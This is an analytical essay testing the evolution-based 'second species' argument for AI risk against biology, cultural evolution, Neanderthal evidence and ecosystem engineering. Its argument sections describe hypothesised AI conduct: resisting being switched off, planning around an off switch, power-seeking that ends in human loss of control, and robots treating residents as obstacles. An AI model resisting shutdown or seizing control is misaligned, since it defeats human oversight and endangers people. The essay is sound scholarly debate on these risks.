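# Would a much more intelligent successor want different things and remake the world dangerously? The argument from evolution to AI

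## What is the argument, and what kind of argument is it?

The second species argument is one of the best-known arguments for the danger of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Humans are more intelligent than the other apes, and the other apes now live or die largely by human decisions. If people build machines much more intelligent than themselves, the argument goes, humanity will end up in the apes' position. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the idea its most familiar form in the book *Human Compatible* (2019). Around ten million years ago the ancestors of the modern gorilla produced, by accident, the lineage that led to humans, and Russell asks how gorillas feel about it. The "gorilla problem", in the definition that AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* quotes from the book, is whether humans can keep "their supremacy and autonomy" once there are machines of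 substantially greater intelligence. (An x-risk, or existential risk, is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects.)

According to a 2024 retelling in the Taipei Times, gorillas stayed at the biological level of the common ancestor while humans grew bigger brains and took over. This is a common mistake, since gorillas have been evolving for exactly as long as humans have and are well suited to the forests they live in. The comparison depends only on the difference in power. People can clear those forests or fence them off, but gorillas cannot do the same to cities.

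### The five premises

Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Humans control the fate of other species because of their intelligence.
2. An agent far more intelligent than humans would gain similar power over humans.
3. Its goals would differ from ours.
4. In pursuing those goals, it would alter the environment and the resources we depend on, to our harm.
5. What holds of organisms holds of AI in the relevant respects.

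Premises 2, 3 and 4 describe the danger as forecasts about a successor, meaning any later agent much more intelligent than those before it, whether or not it descends from them. Premises 1 and 5 are reasons to believe those forecasts. Premise 1 is a claim about natural history, and if premise 5 is true, evidence about animals is also evidence about machines.

The distinction matters because doubts about the forecasts compound. Someone who gave each of the three an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give all three together about a 51% chance. Doubts about premises 1 and 5 work differently. If humans owe their position to something other than intelligence, a superintelligent machine might still take control, but the gorillas' situation would no longer be a reason to expect it.

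### From Butler to Tegmark

The idea is older than the computer. On 13 June 1863, less than four years after Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by the future novelist Samuel Butler. He asked what creature would follow man in "the supremacy of the earth" and answered that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". People kept giving machines more power to regulate themselves, and Butler thought this power would be to machines what intellect had been to the human race.

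Butler's letter contains premise 2 but hardly any of premises 3 and 4. Butler predicts that the machines would want nothing and envy nobody. Man would become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man, and the machines would on the whole be kind, because they would depend on people to feed them, repair them and above all reproduce them. He saw that this protection could end, since machines might one day reproduce without help and people had every interest in bringing that about. The letter is partly a joke (it imagines "a fertile union between two steam engines"), and it ends with a call to destroy every machine immediately.

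Alan Turing considered a simpler safeguard, which was that people might keep thinking machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. He did not put much faith in it, in a passage that Russell (2019) quotes in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. In the preface to *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom observed that the fate of gorillas depends more on humans than on gorillas, as Cocke (2026) recounts in *How to Avoid the Fate of the Gorilla*. *The Economist*'s reviewer wrote of "introducing a second intelligent species onto Earth". In 2015 Bostrom used apes to explain why we shouldn't rely on an off switch. He asked why the chimpanzees, or the Neanderthals, had not flicked humanity's off switch, since they had reasons to and humans do have one (he mimed choking). His answer was that humans are "an intelligent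 adversary" who can anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligent agent would be better at this than we are. This answer, which AI Impacts reproduces, adds a mechanism to the gorilla comparison by explaining that greater intelligence becomes greater power because the more intelligent party foresees the other's moves.

In a 2017 blog post, Sam Altman, now the head of the AI company OpenAI, described the worry in terms of species. Altman wrote that if two species both want something only one can have, in this case dominance, they will come into conflict. This is compatible with premise 3, which says the successor wants something different, because two species can want the same thing and still steer towards different outcomes. A farmer and a gorilla may both want the same hillside, but it would grow maize under the farmer and stay forest under the gorilla. Premise 3 requires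 only that kind of difference, so a successor with very human appetites could satisfy it.

The phrase "second species argument" comes from the AI researcher Richard Ngo, whose report *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) warned that humanity might become only Earth's second most powerful "species". (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can handle the wide range of tasks that people can.) Ngo broke the argument into four premises and claimed a significant chance that all four would come true unless people made a concerted effort to prevent it:

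- People will build AIs much more intelligent than humans.
- Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
- The goals will be misaligned with ours, meaning that they aim at outcomes we would not want.
- Such AIs would gain control of humanity's future.

In the report's conclusion, Ngo ranks the argument's claims by confidence. Ngo was most confident that people will build AIs much more intelligent than humans, then that misaligned ones would gain control, then that their goals would be misaligned, and least confident that they would be agents with large-scale goals at all. The gorilla version makes this last doubt easy to overlook, because animals plainly pursue things and it is easy to assume the successor would too. But its goals can differ from ours only if it has some.

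The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith has written both the shortest version of the argument and some of the most careful criticism of it. The short version, in Carlsmith (2024), starts from the premise that AGIs would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans, and concludes, "That's scary." Carlsmith calls this "very far from airtight logic" but likes it as a prompt to intuition. Carlsmith (2021), *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, had already judged the chimpanzee comparison "suggestive, but far from airtight".

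The argument was circulating widely again in the autumn of 2026. InternetUA's *Надрозумний ШІ може стати новим видом* (2026), a Ukrainian report of an interview with the science communicator Brian Keating, says that Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, urged people to regard superintelligent AI as a new species rather than a tool. Tegmark defined a species as an entity that can preserve its complexity and make copies of itself, which is far looser than a biologist's definition and easy for AI to meet. He described robots that clear land, build factories and manufacture more robots, which would remove the dependence that Butler was counting on. Like Butler, he used horses as an example, observing that people keep horses because they find them useful or like them, but destroy ants that get in the way. In his scenario, if robots decided to cover California with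 data centres and residents tried to save their homes, the robots might treat the residents as an obstacle.

That is premise 4, and it had already been in the news. In September an OpenAI researcher, whom InternetUA names as Dan Selsam, gave the warning summarized in Wright's (2026) headline, *'Runaway Industrialization' Could Make Earth Inhospitable, OpenAI Researcher Warns*. In this scenario, humans could be harmed as a side effect of industrialization, without any hatred of them.

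### Intelligence, goals and selection

In this argument, intelligence means the ability to find effective means to many different ends in many settings. Bostrom works with a similar notion, the capacity for instrumental reasoning, as the essayist Mike Brock notes in a critique of the argument, *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* (2026). The AI researcher François Chollet instead equates intelligence with "skill-acquisition efficiency", roughly how little experience a system needs to become good at something new. In *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, an OpenAI researcher considers almost the same definition and finds that language models lag very far behind people by that measure, since they need enormous amounts of data. The researcher is not reassured, because a system's ability to steer the world can keep rising however inefficiently it learned. Premise 2 depends on that ability rather than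 on how efficiently a system learns.

The writer Kevin Kelly argues that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, so by Kelly's reasoning humans would not be smarter than chimpanzees, but this would do little to protect chimpanzees from humans. Carlsmith makes the same point with houses, noting that a mansion can be better than a shack even though there are many ways for a house to be good.

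A goal is an outcome that an agent's behaviour reliably steers towards. A chess program has the goal of checkmate in this sense, because it heads for checkmate whatever the opponent plays. In this argument, saying that an AI "wants" something means only that it has such a goal, not that it is conscious.

Natural selection happens when individuals in a population vary, their offspring inherit the variations, and some variants leave more copies than others. If darker moths survive better on sooty trees and pass on their colour, the population darkens without planning or foresight. The definition does not require flesh or genes, so some researchers, including Dan Hendrycks, argue that selection will also act on AI systems.

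Inclusive fitness measures how well an organism spreads its genes, both through its own offspring and through help to relatives who carry many of the same genes. A person shares half their genes with their own child and, on average, a quarter with a full sibling's child, so helping a sibling raise two extra children counts for about as much as raising one more of their own. Biologists often say, as shorthand, that selection "wants" organisms to maximise inclusive fitness. Selection keeps whatever traits happened to spread genes in past environments, and the resulting animal need not care about its genes or know that it has any.

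### How to test an analogy

An argument from analogy is an inference that a feature of a familiar case, the source, will also appear in a less familiar one, the target. In the second species argument, the source is humans among other species and the target is advanced AI among humans. In both cases, one party is much more intelligent than the other. The inference is that advanced AI will control the fate of humans, as humans control the fate of other species.

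The number of similarities is a poor test of an analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) repeats an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. "Has the same colour as" follows the same logical rules among swans as "is congruent with" does among line segments, but nobody should conclude that congruent lines gather in groups because white swans do. The philosopher Mary Hesse therefore added two requirements. The known features of the source must be causally connected to the feature being carried over, and the target must not be known to lack the properties essential to that connection. For instance, physicists once modelled heat as a flowing fluid, and on Hesse's account the analogy became unacceptable when they discovered that heat, unlike the fluid, is not conserved. Paul Bartha's later account is more flexible. It requires a clear connection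 in the source, causal or otherwise, and no critical difference in the target. Whether a difference is critical depends on the connection. It is irrelevant, for example, that gorillas and humans have hair and computers do not.

Hesse's requirement that the connection be causal is probably too strict, because a good correlation can sometimes be enough. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory and guessed that metal points would attract lightning too, without knowing of any cause that tied the twelve to the thirteenth. The second species argument has no such list. Only one species has gained this kind of control over the others, and one case cannot show a correlation. Among the other animals, the correlation between intelligence and control looks weak. AI Impacts points out that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but do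 not dominate them in any obvious sense, and Carlsmith notes that the fate of mice was never in the hands of chimpanzees.

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright defends generalising from a single case when it is a careful experiment in which the investigator controls the materials and has secure background knowledge. Human history doesn't meet those conditions. Large brains arrived together with language, nimble hands and cumulative culture (the stock of knowledge and tools that each generation inherits and adds to), and nobody can rerun the last two million years with one of them missing.

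In the 1980s, Russell and Todd Davies proposed that an analogy is sound when, as a general rule, certain factors determine the feature in question. For example, if year, make, mileage, condition, colour and accident history determine a used car's value to a particular buyer, then two cars that match on all six are worth the same to that buyer. The corresponding rule for apes and machines would be that relative intelligence determines which of two species controls the other. The rule is false in that form, because elephants are more intelligent than moths but don't control them. A defender could add a threshold, so that intelligence brings control only once a species can build technology and pass it on, which seems to me the natural repair.

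Under the repaired rule, an AI would also have to match humans on technology and shared knowledge. Carlsmith thinks AI systems could, because non-human agents can form groups and invent tools too.

Control is an obvious candidate for a critical difference. Carlsmith notes that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will control many aspects of how they build AI and what powers they give it. That control may still not be good enough. A second candidate is motivation. Ngo grants that humans owe their success to a "relentless drive to survive and thrive" as well as to intelligence. Evolution gave every animal some such drive, but an AI might lack one.

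How much these gaps matter depends on what the analogy is for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes arguments that aim to make a conclusion probable from arguments that aim only to show it deserves investigation. Darwin used an analogy for the more modest purpose. He thought that what breeders do with domestic animals made natural selection probable "in some very slight degree", and then looked for facts that natural selection could explain. The gorilla comparison meets that standard well enough, but it is weak as a forecast because one uncontrolled case cannot support a numerical probability. Ngo similarly distinguishes how likely the argument is to be correct from how seriously to take it, using an illustration from Russell. If a message from space announced that aliens would land within a century, people could doubt both the message and the aliens' hostility and still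 have good reason to prepare. But Ngo warns against claiming that AI safety would remain a major priority if the chance of catastrophe were much less than 1%.

### Two comparisons that people confuse

Writers who argue from evolution to AI often switch between two comparisons without distinguishing them. The first compares a successor's goals with those of the species it displaces. For example, people want farmland and timber, but gorillas need the forest. The second compares a successor's goals with what the process that made it selected for. For example, natural selection favoured humans who spread their genes, but many humans use contraception.

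In biology, the two comparisons involve different parties. Gorillas did not make humans, and natural selection is not a creature that humans could harm by ignoring it. With AI, both comparisons apply to people, who build the successor and might also be displaced by it. Russell's line about the gorilla's ancestors "creating" humans obscures this difference, because it treats the displaced species as the maker, although those ancestors had no say in whether humans evolved.

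The comparisons also provide evidence for different premises. What happened to gorillas bears on premises 1, 2 and 4, which concern power and its effects on a weaker neighbour. It provides almost no evidence about whether people can give an AI suitable goals, since nobody ever tried to give humans goals that suited gorillas. Contraception bears on premise 3, because a process that selected for one thing produced minds that pursue others. Carlsmith finds the resemblance to machine learning "somewhat sobering", but contraception is not evidence that such minds harm anybody.

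Either kind of mismatch can occur without the other. An AI could drift away from what its training rewarded and end up with a harmless interest in prime numbers. Another could pursue exactly the objective its makers specified and ruin them because they specified it badly. Russell mainly worries about the second case, which has no counterpart in the contraception story.

### The argument without the animals

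In *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, Brock objects that the gorilla comparison lets speakers move from being better at a task to being generally smarter, and then to pursuing a future of one's own choosing, without defending each step. By the time they discuss extinction, "several separate claims have been compressed into a comparative adjective." Brock asks which properties of the animal people are attributing to the software, and how they established that the software has them. The comparison illustrates helplessness without identifying the capacities that would make humans helpless. AI Impacts lists the related objection that a calculator beats every human at sums and dominates nobody, so somebody has to specify which cognitive abilities matter.

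The complaint is fair against the two-line version, but it has less force against versions that spell out the steps, several of which don't rely on animals at all. Carlsmith's main argument concerns systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they model the world accurately enough to predict what gaining power would do for them. Carlsmith argues in six steps. By 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build such systems, and there will be strong incentives to do so. It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would seek it but are still attractive to deploy. Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that cause great harm, this will grow until humanity permanently loses control, and that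 loss will be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith put the chance of all six at about 5% in 2021, and at more than 10% in May 2022.

Each of those steps can be disputed separately, as Brock asked. The step from having objectives to seeking power rests on reasoning about means and ends. Russell argues that a machine would resist being switched off, even without any wish to stay alive, because it cannot achieve its objective once it is off. Bostrom and others use the term instrumental convergence for the general claim that agents with very different final goals would seek some of the same means. Brock is right that resistance to interruption does not prove a fear of death, but this reasoning does not assume such a fear.

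Premise 3 can also be supported without biology. One support is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Another is the difficulty of writing down what people want. In October 2026 Russell called perfectly aligning machines with humans an unattainable aim, and compared trying to specify a powerful system's goals in advance to the wish of King Midas. His remarks appear in Ukrainian in InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026).

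Premise 2 is harder to support without the comparison between humans and other animals. Reasoning about means and ends can show that an agent would have a motive to take control, but not how much control a given advantage in intelligence would give it. Ngo concedes that the main reason to expect AGI to be a major event is that "the history of humanity tells us how important intelligence is". Carlsmith, too, opens the case for caution with Tokyo, the Large Hadron Collider and the Bingham Canyon Mine as examples of how humans have used their intelligence to change their surroundings.

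## Was it intelligence that gave humans power over other species?

Humans are weak and slow for large mammals, and much of the Earth's land is too cold for them without clothes or fire. Yet people live on every continent, and the future of elephants depends more on ivory laws and the spread of farms than on anything elephants do. According to Premise 1, this is because of intelligence. People can devise pit traps and poisoned arrows that stronger animals can't work out how to stop. Under Premise 2, a much better problem-solver would have the same advantage over people.

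How quickly humans spread suggests that they had some general ability that other animals lacked. *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) dates their departure from Africa to between 50,000 and 60,000 years ago. They reached Australia by 45,000 years ago and the Arctic Ocean by 30,000 years ago, and now have a larger range than any other land vertebrate. Genetic change explains only a small part of this. When tropical foragers moved onto the steppes of northern Eurasia, where temperatures fell to −20 °C for months at a time, they made fitted clothes instead of evolving fur.

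In the sense that matters for this argument, a species that lives everywhere from the Kalahari to Greenland is intelligent almost by definition. Researchers disagree about what lets humans live in such different places. John Tooby, Leda Cosmides and Steven Pinker, who study the evolution of the mind, think it is mainly the individual brain, which can reason about cause and effect well enough to improvise tools for an unfamiliar place. Boyd and colleagues think it is mainly what people learn from one another.

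### A threshold or a different cause?

Elephants don't control moths, and chimpanzees don't control mice, despite being more intelligent. Perhaps intelligence brings control only above a threshold that humans alone have crossed, much as water can warm from 20 to 90°C without boiling. Or perhaps humans' power comes from something else that other animals lack, and people credit intelligence because humans have both.

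Early humans help tell these apart, because they had the brains long before they had power over other species. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, and brains had reached roughly their modern size well before people left Africa. Yet Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, puts the human population of 70,000 years ago at perhaps a few hundred thousand, and farming began only about 10,000 years ago. If there is a threshold, crossing it did not bring power quickly, because something had to build up first.

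### What people learn from each other

On the rival account, humans gained their power over other species through cumulative culture. Boyd and colleagues support this with cases in which people's knowledge changed while their brains stayed the same.

In 1845 Sir John Franklin, an experienced Arctic traveller, set out to find the North West Passage with two ships, a select crew, a large library and three years' food. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island, and every man died. The Netsilik Inuit had lived there for almost a thousand years, and their name for the main harbour means "lots of fat". The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island in 1903 and 1904. He learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing and hunt seals, and his crew survived. Franklin's men were presumably no less intelligent than Amundsen's, but they never learned the Netsilik's methods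 for living there.

A group can also lose what it knows. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed the older, more knowledgeable members of the Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland. For about forty years the survivors had no kayaks, fish spears or bows. They remembered these tools but could not work out how to make them, and their numbers fell. Around 1862 migrants from Baffin Island brought the tools back, the Polar Inuit adopted them at once, and the population grew again.

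Improvement doesn't always require insight either. In 1824 a Greenland hunter named Jens Reimer fixed a wooden plate to the stern of his kayak, imitating a ship's rudder, to keep the boat steady enough for shooting. The plate worked badly, but younger hunters copied it. They were embarrassed by their crude versions and hid them below the waterline, where the plates turned out to keep the kayak steady.

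All this explains why people need culture, but not why chimpanzees, who also live in groups and watch one another, have nothing comparable. Herrmann, Call, Tomasello and colleagues (2007) tested one answer in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*. They gave 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half, who could talk but had no schooling. Ten tasks concerned the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward or choosing the larger quantity, and six were social, such as following someone's gaze. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have outperformed the apes by similar margins on both kinds of task.

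| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tasks, average | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Social tasks, average | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after watching a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |

The toddlers were no better than chimpanzees at tasks with objects, but far better at learning from others. Tomasello and his co-authors concluded that this early talent for social learning lets children learn everything else, including the mathematics and engineering that later put them far ahead of chimpanzees.

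The tie on physical tasks may mean less than it seems to. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave the same tests to 18 macaques and baboons, which scored much like the apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* later reported a similar result for ravens. A test on which so many species score alike may be too coarse to detect real differences. Herrmann and colleagues also noticed that the children did better on the physical tasks that required them to infer a cause before acting. They allow that the distinctive human talent might be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

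The apes lived in sanctuaries, in close contact with people, and had been around human tools and habits for years. They still copied the demonstrated solution only about a tenth of the time or less. Human culture did little for them because they lacked brains suited to absorbing it. Franklin's crew had good brains, but these helped little without the local culture. In *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, Derex and Boyd (2015) found that both reasoning and culture mattered in a computer experiment where people and learning bots developed virtual artefacts. Human reasoning played an important part in the innovations, but groups made more complex artefacts than any isolated individual could make in the same time.

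Culture, too, has to pass a threshold before it gives a species power over others. When conservationists moved bighorn sheep to places where earlier herds had died out, the sheep did not migrate at first. Over generations they learned to follow the spring grass uphill and got steadily better at it, according to *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture*. Even some insects can learn from others what they could not invent alone, as *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* reports. Yet neither animal controls the fate of other species. I think human power came from knowledge that accumulated faster than people lost it, which required both an unusual brain and a large number of connected people.

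### The Neanderthals

When Bostrom asked why nobody had flicked humanity's off switch, he named both chimpanzees and Neanderthals, but the two cases are very different. Neanderthals had slightly larger brains than modern humans on average, and they lived across Europe and western Asia for hundreds of thousands of years. They disappeared about 40,000 years ago, within a few thousand years of meeting *Homo sapiens* in large numbers. If modern humans outwitted them, their disappearance is the closest thing in the record to one intelligent species using greater intelligence to displace another.

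Researchers have often inferred from the different shape of Neanderthal skulls that Neanderthals had weaker language, planning or memory. In *Neanderthal brain and cognition reconsidered*, Schoenemann, Holloway and colleagues (2026) compared the implied differences in brain anatomy with the differences between two groups of living people. They estimated the volumes of 13 brain regions in both groups, which Live Science's *Neanderthals' brains weren't to blame for their demise, new study suggests* describes as 100 Han Chinese people and 100 Americans of European ancestry. In 9 of the 13 regions, the two modern groups differed from each other by more than Neanderthals reportedly differed from the *Homo sapiens* of their time, and nobody considers the modern differences evolutionarily significant.

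Schoenemann and colleagues calculate that the Neanderthal differences predict a cognitive gap of at most 0.14 standard deviations. That is about two IQ points. If abilities in both groups followed a bell curve with the same spread, a randomly chosen modern human would outscore a randomly chosen Neanderthal about 54% of the time.

The calculation relies on a weak link between the size of brain regions and ability. If anatomy hardly predicts cognition, similar anatomy is poor evidence that Neanderthals thought as well as we do, although the calculation does remove the main reason for believing that they didn't. Naomichi Ogihara, a co-author of the 2018 work that found a smaller cerebellum in Neanderthals, raises a different objection in Cottier (2026), *Neanderthals may have been just as smart as modern human peers*. He argues that even a small average difference in thinking or behaviour could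 matter over many generations.

Explanations that don't involve intelligence also have gaps. Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues (2026), in *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe*, examined DNA from 27 Neanderthals at ten sites in Belgium and France. These late Neanderthals showed no sign of the inbreeding found in an earlier population in the Altai mountains, and harmful mutations had not built up over time, so genetic decline looks unlikely to have caused their disappearance there. Schoenemann favours "genetic swamping", in which a small population disappears by interbreeding with a much larger one. But the Belgian and French Neanderthals had no recent modern human ancestry, even though the two species overlapped in the region.

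In Day (2026), *The Neanderthal extinction mystery just got even stranger*, the palaeoanthropologist Chris Stringer offers a way to reconcile these findings. If fertile Neanderthals joined *Homo sapiens* groups and had their children there, genes would pass only from Neanderthals to *Homo sapiens*, and the Neanderthal groups would shrink. The causes may also have varied by place. *Spatial resilience and population replacement in Europe during MIS 3* suggests that *Homo sapiens* played a more active part in western Europe, while in the southeast the loosely connected Neanderthal groups were more vulnerable to chance and absorption.

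The Neanderthals are therefore weak support for premise 1, but they give little reassurance about premise 2. They suggest that a population can disappear when it meets newcomers who are individually hardly cleverer but are more numerous or better connected. Machines could also outnumber humans, although interbreeding has no direct equivalent with them.

### Was the human leap a one-off?

If culture caused the human leap, the next issue is whether anything similar could happen to AI. The AI researcher Quintin Pope thinks the human case gives no reason to expect it. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, was responding to a fear that AI will suddenly gain ability across many fields at once while methods for keeping it safe fail. People who expect this "sharp left turn" often point to human history, in which evolution worked slowly for millions of years and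 then produced a species that transformed its own abilities in an evolutionary instant. Pope's argument runs as follows:

1. An animal learns throughout its life, but its learning dies with it. Only genes reach the next generation, and selection changes those slightly each time.
2. Learning is vastly faster than selection. A brain that updates itself twice a second for twenty years makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time evolution takes to make one.
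3. Human culture let some of this learning survive. Even if only one part in 10,000 got through, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genes.
4. The leap was therefore huge because the earlier waste was huge. Brains themselves had been improving smoothly, and no sudden improvement in them is needed to explain it.
5. AI developers don't waste learning on this scale. They put most of their computing power into a single large training run and keep the result, so there is no billionfold reserve to release.

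One objection to the last step is that companies do train new models from scratch. Pope replies that each leading model uses so much more computing power than its predecessor that reusing the old work would gain little. For example, if every model uses ten times as much as the one before, all the earlier models together used only about a ninth as much as the newest. Pope compares evolution to a car company run by "insane space clowns" who fit landmines as hubcaps. Their cars explode, but this is no evidence about whether other manufacturers' cars will.

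Critics have disputed the history. Many animals pass on some of what they learn, by teaching, by being imitated or by altering the surroundings their young grow up in. Chimpanzees have cracked nuts with stone hammers for more than 4,000 years. If passing on more knowledge was so valuable, it is odd that animals' ability to do so stayed limited for so long. Perhaps the decisive change came when ideas began to evolve, spreading and recombining across many brains until people had fire, symbolic language and trade. A process like that could start abruptly, and nobody knows what its equivalent in AI would be. Pope can answer that what matters is each generation improving on the last, which imitation among animals rarely allows. But step 1 is too strong as stated, and concluding that evolution is irrelevant to AI requires more confidence about how culture took off than the evidence supports.

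A second reply is that the leap in human abilities should worry people about AI at least slightly, because a gradual rise over millions of years would reasonably have reassured them. Pope's defence is that the leap is not evidence about AI once we know what caused it and have checked that the cause is absent in AI's case. This holds if Pope is right about the cause, so the leap counts as evidence only to the extent that Pope might be wrong about it.

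The reply I find most persuasive is that AI still has a bottleneck. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when Pope wrote, could follow a new explanation in one conversation but retained none of it in the next. Later products partly fix this by saving notes. A company could go further by collecting what a million copies of a model learn at work and training it into the next version, so that every new copy starts with the experience of all of them. Humans have never been able to do this, since each child has to learn to read from the beginning. The gain could be far less than billionfold and still matter.

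In the same essay, Pope allows that progress could be rapid if AIs contribute to AI research or seek out their own training data, but predicts that either route would be less abrupt than the human leap and easier to study along the way. The first route is now open, since AI companies use their own models to write code and help with research. A sudden leap would give people much less warning than a steep climb, but Premise 2 is compatible with both, because an AI could overtake humanity gradually.

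### Horseshoe crabs and the value of lasting

Klotz challenges the premises differently, by asking whether general intelligence is such a successful strategy. Horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years with little change in form, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, and cyanobacteria (bacteria that live by photosynthesis) have lasted roughly three billion. Intelligence did not help in mass extinctions either. The animals that survived the asteroid impact 66 million years ago tended to be small, with broad diets, and able to shelter in burrows or water. Klotz also cites a finding that larger-brained mammals face a higher risk of extinction today because they breed slowly. Humans went from farming to nuclear weapons in only about 10,000 years.

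The main comparison, between horseshoe crabs' 450 million years and humans' 300,000, is uneven because the first figure covers a whole group of related genera and the second covers only one species. A fairer comparison would set horseshoe crabs against primates or mammals. Klotz concedes a further bias, that we can compare ourselves only with lineages that have survived. Klotz also says that the strongest general predictor of survival in mass extinctions is a wide geographic range, which humans have.

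Long survival is also weak evidence of a species' power over others. Horseshoe crabs have survived for 450 million years, yet drug companies catch them and bleed them to test injections for contamination. A species can dominate its neighbours for a short time and then destroy itself, which is roughly what Klotz fears for humans. An AI successor could do the same. If it ran the world for a century before destroying itself, it would have failed on evolutionary timescales, but that would not help the people it displaced. Klotz argues that even AI with the right goals would face this danger, because any mind able to change the world so deeply can make changes whose results it cannot predict.

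### Collective capability

The dispute over intelligence and culture changes what premise 2 has to claim. A lone human has little power over a gorilla, because human power comes from belonging to a population with rifles, roads and written records. To gain similar power over humans, AI would have to outmatch what people can do together through their laboratories, armies and governments, not just reason better than any single person.

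That is a harder requirement to meet than the gorilla comparison suggests, but AI would not have to meet it the way humans did. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they begin with much of the culture that took people tens of thousands of years to accumulate. The case of Franklin's crew also shows only that people can't quickly reinvent such knowledge, and nobody knows how much a far more capable mind could work out alone.

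Research on the "collective brain", meaning a society considered as a single problem-solver, suggests roughly where groups of AIs would be strong. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* identifies three things that drive innovation: the size and connectedness of the group, how accurately members learn from each other, and how varied their knowledge is. Software does very well on the first two, since it can run in millions of copies that exchange messages in seconds, and copying a file is more accurate than any apprenticeship. It is weakest on variety, because a million copies of one model are likely to share the same blind spots. Instant sharing of everything may not be ideal either, since Derex and Boyd found that groups did best when they were large but only partly connected.

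In late 2026, AI agents already work in large teams, but people still set their tasks and build the chips and power stations they depend on. Premise 2 concerns what such teams could do once they no longer needed people.

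## How do species change the environment that others depend on?

According to premise 4, a successor would harm people by altering the environment they depend on. Every species alters its surroundings, but most do little damage to their neighbours. The biological record helps show why some do more.

Beavers are a mild example of a species that changes the environment others depend on. A colony cuts down trees, dams a stream and floods the land behind the dam, creating a wetland that may last for centuries. *Organisms as ecosystem engineers* (Jones, Lawton and Shachak, 1994) introduced the term "ecosystem engineer" for an organism that changes the supply of resources to other species by changing the physical state of materials. A beaver is an engineer for the frogs that breed in its pond, but not for a wolf that eats it, because being food doesn't count. The dam helps aquatic life and harms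 land species upstream, and neither group has much direct effect on the beavers in return. Jones and colleagues expect most engineering to be similarly one-sided. They also list factors that make its effects larger, including how much each individual does, how many individuals there are, how widely they live and how long their works last.

Laland, Matthews and Feldman (2016), in *An introduction to niche construction theory*, define niche construction as organisms modifying their own and each other's evolutionary niches, where a niche is the sum of the selection pressures on a population. To qualify, an organism must change its environment significantly, and the change must affect natural selection on that species or another. Dairy farming is an example, because among people who kept cattle, adults who could digest milk left more descendants. Biologists agree that niche construction happens,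 but disagree about whether it should count as an evolutionary process alongside natural selection.

Neither idea requires the organism to intend the change. In an article from the Cary Institute, Jones says that it makes no difference to an ecologist whether an elephant means to rip up a bush. When snails in the Negev desert eat lichens that grow inside rocks, they grind the rock into soil that supports other life. An organism can also change its environment without moving anything. *Lifespan Development Seen through Niche Construction Theory* quotes the original definition of niche construction by John Odling-Smee, Laland and Feldman, which covers changes that organisms make through their "metabolism, activities, and choices", so a microbe's waste gas counts.

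### The Great Oxidation Event

The most drastic known case of niche construction began with such a gas, oxygen. Photosynthesis needs a source of electrons, and many early bacteria got them from dissolved iron, hydrogen or hydrogen sulphide. The ancestors of today's cyanobacteria got them from water, which is far more abundant. Splitting water produces oxygen, which the bacteria released as waste.

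Before this oxygen built up, the air contained less than about a hundred-thousandth as much oxygen as it does today, according to *The Great Oxygenation Event as a consequence of ecological dynamics* (Olejarz, Iwasa and colleagues, 2021). Afterwards it contained perhaps 1% to 10% as much as today. Rocks record the change in several ways. River sediments from before the event contain grains of pyrite and uraninite, which oxygen breaks down, but later sediments do not. Red beds, which get their colour from rusted iron, became common only afterwards. A pattern of sulphur isotopes that forms only in almost oxygen-free air also disappeared.

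The Great Oxidation Event lasted hundreds of millions of years. Lyons, Tino and colleagues (2024), in *Co-evolution of early Earth environments and microbial life*, date its beginning to between 2.5 and 2.4 billion years ago and its end to between 2.1 and 2.0 billion, with oxygen rising and falling in between. They think cyanobacteria were already producing oxygen about 3 billion years ago. If so, iron in the sea and gases such as methane and hydrogen consumed most of it for hundreds of millions of years before it could build up in the air. Trost, Gennis and colleagues (2025), in *Oxygen reductase origin followed the great oxidation event*, defend the minority view that cyanobacteria began making oxygen only shortly before the event. They argue that the apparent traces of earlier oxygen may come from oxygen that reached the rocks long after they formed.

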